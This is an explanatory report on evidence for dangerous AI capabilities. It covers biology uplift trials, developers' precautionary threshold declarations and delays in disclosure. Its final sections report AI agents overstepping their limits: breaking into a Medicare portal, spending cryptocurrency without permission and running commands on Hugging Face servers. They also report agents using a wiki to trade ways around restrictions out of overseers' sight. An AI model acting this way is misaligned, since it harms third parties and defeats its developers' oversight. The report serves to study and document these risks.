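Even so, AI had clearly passed this baseline by April 2025, and the gap has since widened. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the tests in its system card. Open-weight models have passed the baseline too. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection reports that its model Beam scored 52% on a text-only version of the test, compared with 21.1% for experts.

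These scores compare a model with an expert. They do not measure how much better a novice does with the model's help, or whether anyone can turn a correct answer into a working experiment. How such scores relate to laboratory ability is still an open question. In 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave a University of Virginia team $3.4 million to study it, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026).

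### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from an eight-week trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people, while earlier hands-on trials had involved ten or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

The participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group.

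The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Using harmless materials, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

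Before the trial began, the researchers chose their main measure, the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, participants with near-full attendance | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 1.28 |

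The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Forecasters had expected AI to provide a clear benefit.

AI seems to have helped with cell culture, where the group that had it succeeded about six days sooner. The p-value was 0.059 among all participants, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and 0.025 among those who attended nearly every session. But the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the added chance of a false positive. A common correction would require a p-value below 0.0125, which neither result meets, so the finding is only suggestive.

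Other signs pointed to a small benefit. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also combined all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%.

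The control group's results also give later trials a baseline that previously had to be guessed. Five novices completed the core tasks without AI, and more than half of the group succeeded at cell culture, which specialists had thought would be hard to learn without a teacher. These figures overstate what a lone beginner could do, because Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and let participants work on the tasks separately.

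### What a trial of 153 people can detect

A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. For two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a trial detects 80% of the time is roughly

p₁ − p₀ = 2.49 × √{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n}

where p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ is the rate with it. The factor 2.49 reflects the 80% power and the trial's one-sided 5% significance test. With p₀ at 6.6% and n at 76, the two sides balance when p₁ is about 20%. AI would have had to triple the completion rate for Active Site to be reasonably sure of noticing.

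The researchers reached much the same conclusion, estimating that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the formula above, a trial would need about 500 participants to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

When it planned the trial, Active Site assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a difference that 150 people would have been enough to detect. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and the comparison rested on only nine successes.

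Other trials of dangerous abilities will have the same difficulty, because the tasks that matter most for safety are often the hardest and produce the fewest successes to compare. The Active Site result is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it does not justify a headline that AI "does not help" novices in the laboratory. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of the success rate, which could still be serious if many people tried.

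### Larger gains on a computer

In the same month, Zhang and colleagues published a trial with a very different result. It used many of the same models, but participants did all of the tasks on a computer. They answered questions from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

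The large ratio partly reflects a low starting point. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even novices with AI got most answers wrong. The trial also had fewer participants than its number of benchmarks suggests. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written questions, alternating between AI and no AI, and another 47 people did the programming tasks, typically one each.

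Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The comparison somewhat favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had at most half an hour per question. The models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them.

Anthropic has run smaller trials in which people write plans. In 2025, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gives average scores of 63% with that model and 25% without AI, a ratio of about 2.5. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards. With so few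 people per group, one or two very able participants can shift the average noticeably.

Anthropic later gave biologists with doctorates a harder task, planning the reconstruction of a virus. With Claude Opus 4.5, they reportedly scored 1.97 times as high as with the internet alone. In the trial of Mythos Preview, graders counted critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to ruin a plan. *Section 2* reports an average of 4.3 for participants with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, so its higher failure count is odd and suggests that small trials can misrank models.

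### Why the measures disagree

Most of these results concern models from a single period, the spring and summer of 2025.

| Measure | Baseline | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts with the internet | Model alone scored about 2 times as high |
| Computer tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | Novices with the internet | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Weapons planning (Anthropic) | Contractors with the internet | About 2.5 times the score |
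| Core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | Novices with the internet | 0.79 times the completion rate |

The same generation of models had passed a plausible danger threshold on some of these measures but had not demonstrably reached it on others. These results are consistent because a ratio depends on how well people do without AI. If novices answer 5% of questions correctly on their own, their score can rise up to twentyfold. In cell culture, the success rate was 55% with the internet alone, so even perfect help could not have doubled it.

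The difference between people with and without AI also narrows with time. People take a written test before they have had time to learn the answers, whereas novices with eight weeks can watch videos, make mistakes and try again. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most useful resource. Suppose that 60% of novices with only the internet eventually arrive at a sound plan, that 90% do so with AI, and that one in ten people with a sound plan can carry it out. AI then raises the overall success rate from 6% to 9%. A trial with 76 people per group would detect that difference only about one time in six.

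*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written studies with those from laboratory studies. It recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. The date given in a first-appearance claim depends on which of these the claim is about. AI could outscore virologists on written questions by April 2025 at the latest. Nobody has shown that AI had tripled a novice's chance of finishing the laboratory work by summer 2025, though a smaller gain has not been ruled out.

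### Refusals, weak users and wrong advice

A trial will underestimate uplift if the models refuse to help. This is a fair criticism of the RAND study, whose teams used public chatbots and ran into refusals, but it applies less to the later trials. OpenAI used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less, Anthropic removed its safeguards, and Active Site had the developers' safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on, but 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

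A stronger objection is that novices use AI badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out what went wrong. In the computer trial, the models succeeded without a human partner, which also suggests that people were wasting some of the models' ability. A co-author of the Active Site study explains in an article for METR (2026) that a trial measures the model and its users together. Real attackers might be more skilled or have better tools. However, Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that heavier users of AI did better at cell culture.

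The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND to reanalyse the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They focused on the part of the cloning task where participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the physical work. A computer can make these choices using only the data provided.

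In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. This made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and later used the wrong ones. In the reanalysis, only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

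If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task. That figure is probably too high, because people who choose the right materials may also be better in the laboratory. The reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it cannot produce a new estimate of uplift. It does show that faulty advice was part of the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. They also found the older models less reliable when a question was poorly worded, so better models may partly make up for users' inexperience.

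The Active Site result bears on a wider dispute about "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that people usually learn by doing. Some commentators saw the result as proof that tacit knowledge protects society from untrained attackers. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. The control group's success at cell culture supports that argument on that task, but the low completion rate for the full sequence shows that substantial barriers remained, at least within eight weeks.

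### The missing trials with experts

No large laboratory trial has tested whether AI helps experienced biologists. They could be the first to reach a dangerous level of capability with its help, because they can recognise a wrong answer, ask a precise follow-up question and do the physical work. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, though the difference could have been due to chance. Anthropic's later trials with biologists suggest the same, but participants only had to produce a written plan.

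A risk ratio can also make an important gain among experts look small. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3 and the gain is 2 percentage points. If it raises an expert team's chance from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5 but the gain is 20 points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly argues that states and other well-resourced groups may get little relative uplift, but that modest improvements for them could have large consequences.

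Trials that test experts on original research are difficult to run because experts are harder to recruit than beginners, and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Until someone runs one, finding no effect among novices cannot show when AI first becomes dangerous when used by more skilled people.

### Results that arrive late

The Active Site paper appeared 180 days after the trial ended. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to the METR article, and participants received two of them only in its last weeks. RAND's study, published in January 2024, used models from the summer of 2023. A null result is therefore about an older generation of models, and readers who apply it to current ones are extrapolating.

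The METR article proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker written tests that developers can repeat for each model. Staff time and experience are bigger obstacles to this than money. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and few teams have the necessary experience. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a written biology benchmark.

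Newer trials have been larger or faster, but none has replaced it. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, reported on 527 non-experts who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some participants used an unreleased AI model from the start, some worked without AI, and others wrote a plan without AI and revised it with the model on a second day. Nobody carried out the plans. Experts graded them without knowing who had used the model.

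The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology, with 139 participants, did not. Such a strict standard protects against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. In chemistry, for example, AI helped people revise the operational parts of their plans, but the gain did not meet the standard.

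Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial with only 20 participants and no group without AI. Participants had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

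Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The scores of zero do suggest that most beginners gain little from either model in five hours. But the trial had no internet-only group, so we can't tell how much of the one high score was due to AI. And if one novice in ten could use a model effectively, there would be a 35% chance that a group of ten included no such person.

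Trials that compare one model with another are becoming more common outside biology too. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make AI training software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This design is useful when few people still work without AI, but it measures only the difference between the two models. If three successive models each multiplied novices' success rate by 1.4, novices using the third would succeed at 2.7 times the rate of those without AI, yet a trial the size of Active Site's would probably miss all three increases.

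## Developers' declarations that a danger threshold has been reached

A laboratory trial with novices can take more than a year to prepare and run, but developers release new models every few months. Developers therefore rely on quicker tests to decide whether a model may have reached a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards. Readers often take the resulting announcement to mean that a dangerous capability has appeared for the first time, even when the developer has said only that it is being careful.

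### How a developer decides

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly define danger thresholds by the harm a model could make possible, rather than by a test score. Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying them. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Neither definition quantifies how much help is enough.

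Nobody can safely test the harm itself, so developers look for warning signs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models look for mistakes in 52 laboratory procedures that scientists wrote from their own experience. Twelve scientists with doctorates took the same test, and OpenAI uses their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its warning level. A higher score indicates a lot of knowledge about fixing experiments, but the model may still be unable to guide a novice through making a weapon.

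Anthropic also applies a safety margin. A model needs stronger safeguards if it reaches the threshold, or if Anthropic has not yet established that it is "sufficiently far below" it. In simplified form, the rule is

activate safeguards if estimated ability + uncertainty + margin ≥ threshold

Suppose ability rises by 2 points a month on some scale, the threshold is 50, the uncertainty is 8 points and the margin is 4. A developer that subtracts the uncertainty and the margin from the threshold acts when its estimate reaches 38, six months before the estimate reaches 50. Anthropic does not publish such numbers, but any rule of this kind takes effect before the developer thinks the model has probably crossed the threshold.

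The last step in declaring that a model has reached a danger threshold is a judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and other evidence, and the company's leaders decide.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of answers about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls meant mainly to stop non-state groups from stealing the model's weights.

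Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on important tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards.

Anthropic had decided to use the ASL-3 safeguards before it finished testing Opus 4. It had judged Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold not to need them, but noticed some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. After launching Sonnet 3.7, it decided to use the safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them, partly to gain practice with them. The date when Anthropic activated ASL-3 therefore reflects its release schedule as well as Opus 4's ability.

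Tests of Opus 4 added to the concern. The model did better on tasks about acquiring viruses and in Anthropic's small uplift trial, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released the same day, improved less and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold.

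Press accounts made this sound more definite. Perrigo's TIME article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, opens with the warning that new AI models might help terrorists engineer a pandemic. In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, says that someone could try to make something like COVID and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Further down, he says, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, in the online AI publication Obsolete, refers to Opus 4 "reaching ASL-3" and calls it a model that Anthropic "classified as risky".

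Both articles also report Anthropic's uncertainty, but a reader who remembers only "reaching ASL-3" will conclude that AI has been able to help novices make biological weapons since 22 May 2025. The phrase made more sense under Anthropic's original 2023 policy, which described ASL-3 as the "next level of risk", something a model could reach. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, and the levels now refer to sets of safeguards, which a company can switch on early.

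### Whether the tests justified the decision

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, examined eight developers' tests for biological risk. Its paper *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its ASL-3 safeguards.

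These conclusions are compatible because the tests are better at showing safety than danger. A model that does badly on biology questions probably adds little risk. A high score is ambiguous because real weapons work also requires manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory. By May 2025, leading models scored close to the maximum on most public biology benchmarks, so those benchmarks could no longer provide evidence that the models were safe, though the scores did not show that they were dangerous.

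Epoch AI could say little about the unpublished tests because developers gave few details. In its uplift trial, for example, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. The group without AI scored 25% on average, so a fivefold improvement would require a score of 125%. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100%, no model could have produced a fivefold improvement.

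Defenders of the decision reply that a precaution does not need proof. Safeguards are worthwhile if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, H is the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C is their cost, including the legitimate research they obstruct. If H is 50 times C, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever p is above 2%. A developer with those figures should activate them even if it is 95% sure that the model is below the threshold. This is a good argument for the safeguards, but it also means that their activation can be very weak evidence that a capability has arrived.

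The first declaration also does not show which model first had the ability. Epoch AI considered OpenAI's o4-mini, released a month before Anthropic's Opus 4, about as capable as Opus 4 overall, but nobody knew how it would perform in Anthropic's uplift trial. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published no information about biological testing.

### OpenAI's first "High" classifications

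In June 2025, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level. On 17 July it applied the label for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. It applied the label because earlier models were "already on the cusp" and several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold.

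No single test result marked a sudden change. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, notes that ChatGPT agent did about as well on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without the High label. Testers from SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. It also failed on 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. Seven experts who tried it at OpenAI's request rated its knowledge close to an expert's but found errors that could set a moderately experienced attacker back by months.

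If OpenAI's models improved in small steps, o3 may already have crossed the threshold in April, or ChatGPT agent may still have been below it in July. OpenAI did not claim to know. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at the company, told the public that it had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence, and that a colleague said releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible." The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised this approach in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need.

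To reach OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, a model must remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* described that model as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. OpenAI first gave a model this rating on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex.

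OpenAI used three tests as warning signs: professional hacking exercises, attacks on real web applications (CVE-Bench) and attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI calls passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, because the simulated network had no active defenders and web flaws are only one kind of flaw. As before, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had High capability but said it could not rule it out.

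The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench. But the two models' scores were close, at 90% and 87%. OpenAI used 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be due to chance. The two models did equally well on the hacking exercises. Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, which reports separate tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, calls the High label a "conservative deployment posture". The model completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios.

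### The wording in 2026

Most of these decisions are precautionary, including some from late 2026.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN weapons (ASL-3) | Could not rule it out |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology, High | No definitive evidence |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity, High | Could not rule it out |
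| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | Could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | Believed the model met it |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Biology, High | Precautionary, open to revision |

Critical is OpenAI's highest danger threshold. A model meets it in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra and disclosed this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Twenty-five days later, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

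Stronger evidence supported this statement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes experiments in which the company's experts gave Astra a goal but no ideas or technical guidance. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser's protective sandbox using previously unknown flaws. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

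Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI has not said how many systems count as "many". By the end of August 2026, Astra could clearly find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-protected software, but whether it met every part of the Critical definition is a matter of judgement.

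More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its models as High in biology only as a precaution. Astra passed the warning level on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI says further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* also says the company is "treating" those models as High in biology and cybersecurity.

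By April 2026, Anthropic had moved to a third version of its policy. In that month's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it presented its conclusions as assessments of risk, with separate findings on autonomy and on chemical and biological weapons. Risk depends on safeguards and on who can use a model, as well as on the model's abilities, so a low risk rating does not imply that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

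### Why the dates can be too early or too late

Precaution tends to make declarations come too early, and it can also affect test scores. On a 60-question test of practical biology, Astra scored 63%, below the warning level of 80%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating a model, and this raised the score to 90%. The figures imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Astra got 86% of the other 44 questions right, so the adjustment was reasonable here. Still, the adjusted score is an upper limit on what Astra could have scored, not a measurement of what it knows.

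Vague thresholds can delay a declaration, because a developer can keep deciding that a model has not yet done enough to meet them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025, graded the policies of 12 companies. Eight scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. The highest overall scores were Anthropic's 34% and OpenAI's 33%, and the median was 18%.

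OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is more specific. It includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months, which outsiders with the right data could check. SaferAI graded companies' written commitments against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score does not show that a company made a bad decision about any particular model.

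Developers also have a commercial reason to delay a declaration, since it brings expensive safeguards and inconveniences customers. According to the grading, OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to take competitors' practices into account. Under its policy, for instance, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without them. A model could then cross a threshold without prompting new safeguards or an announcement.

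A company can also rewrite a threshold before a model reaches it. SaferAI found that some commitments seemed to have weakened over time without a clear justification. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete accused it of doing this. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would serve as warning signs, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete, the policy in force in May 2025 did not include those tests.

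Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had published its changes, and that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also denied that it could change the policy at will, saying that changes need the approval of its board, in consultation with a trust set up to oversee the company. Obsolete acknowledged that a marked-up document on Anthropic's website discussed the change, though the main list of revisions did not highlight it. Close readers could therefore learn of the change, but without published warning signs, outsiders could not check Anthropic's statement that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, or tell when a later model would.

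Changes to tests, even improvements, cause similar problems, because a model can pass one version of a test and fail the next without any change in its ability. On its virology test, OpenAI compared models with a human score of 40% in July 2025, 22.1% in February 2026 and 31% in September 2026. That September, it also replaced most of its tests for Critical ability in biology and described the new warning levels as preliminary.

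### The staged release of GPT-2

The argument over precautionary announcements goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it released only a small version. Many headlines called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release". OpenAI had been less certain. It described the decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

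The company released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November 2019. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and its partners had found that people considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's. Two recent Brown University graduates had also built and released their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

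Critics saw the episode as hype. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce its work. The lack of observed misuse and the modest gain in credibility support the view that the early warnings were exaggerated. The secrecy also made the claim hard for outsiders to judge when it was getting the most attention.

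Defenders of the staged release point out that it was an easy, reversible precaution. It gave researchers nine months to study misuse and develop ways to detect generated text, and it encouraged other developers to think about the risks before publishing a model. The absence of misuse also does not prove that the delay was unnecessary, because few people outside OpenAI had access to a model of that size for the first six months. But that absence does not support the headlines that treated February 2019 as the date when AI writing became too dangerous for the public.

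## What developers publish late or not at all

OpenAI announced GPT-2 nine months before it released the full model, but it announced GPT-4 only on the day of release. According to *How useful is the information you get*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 (the long first phase of training) about seven months before releasing it on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, 2023). During those months, outsiders had to judge the state of AI from weaker models.

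### How long the delays have been

In cases with reasonably firm dates, the gap between an event and its publication ranges from ten days to about seven months.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 | About August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its models | Mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | About 2 months |
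| OpenAI agents began posting on a German wiki | May 2026 | Early September 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 97 days |
| An OpenAI model spent cryptocurrency without permission | 26 June 2026 | Mid-October 2026 | About 16 weeks |
| OpenAI agents ran commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 10 days |

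These gaps start from different kinds of event, so an average would mean little. The gap in the espionage case, for example, starts when Anthropic noticed the campaign, which was already under way. In most of these cases the ability probably existed before the event, so the full delay was longer than the gap.

Documents tabled in Australia's parliament show where the time went in the Medicare case. As Information Age reports in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September. The government told the public on 24 September, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare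 Portal*. In Australian time, the delay breaks down as follows:

97 days = 54 until OpenAI recorded the breach + 29 until it told the agency + 14 until the public knew

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI had recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation for the next 29 days: it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account. OpenAI also said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government was slow too. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it for nine days.

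Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its models misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's disclosures came from an audit of 141,006 test runs, carried out after OpenAI's first incident became public. A cluster of announcements like this mostly reflects when companies searched their records. A forecaster who plotted the announcement dates would see a jump in dangerous behaviour in the autumn, months after much of it had happened.

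One of OpenAI's 19 cases dates from 6 October and became public within ten days. The company's expanded monitoring may have shortened the delay, but any recent case on the list must have had a short delay, because recent cases with long delays are not public yet. If an unpublished incident is equally likely to come out on any given day and the average delay is 100 days, only about 45% of the incidents from 60 days ago would be public. Cases that a company never publishes would make the true average even longer.

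The delay also depends on how a developer classifies an event. The agents on the German wiki were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. In May they discovered they could edit DSEWiki, an obscure programming site, and used it to exchange answers and ways around restrictions, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits there. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. A letter from the Office of US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites the researchers' suggestion that the company knew by June.

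OpenAI's explanation, according to SiliconANGLE, was that the wiki activity looked like another instance of misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), which it had already documented in its research. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed its role a day after making the connection. By then, Hugging Face had announced the break-in, so it would have been hard for OpenAI to stay silent.

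OpenAI also said the industry had no standard for reporting misalignment. On 16 September it introduced its own framework for tracking and disclosing such cases. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) welcomed the framework but noted that the process "remains internal and voluntary". OpenAI therefore still decides which events to report and when.

### Models that stay inside the company

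On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. They contained solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The manuscripts show that the ability existed by that date, but outsiders could not run the model or test earlier checkpoints to find out when it arose. The released models they could use to track AI progress were weaker.

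The public record of dangerous capabilities lags because developers usually tie disclosure to a model's release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern models they use internally, reports that developers usually publish a system card on the day they release a model or shortly afterwards. OpenAI promises to publish the findings of its danger tests "with each frontier model release". The promise does not cover a model that stays inside the company, however capable it is.

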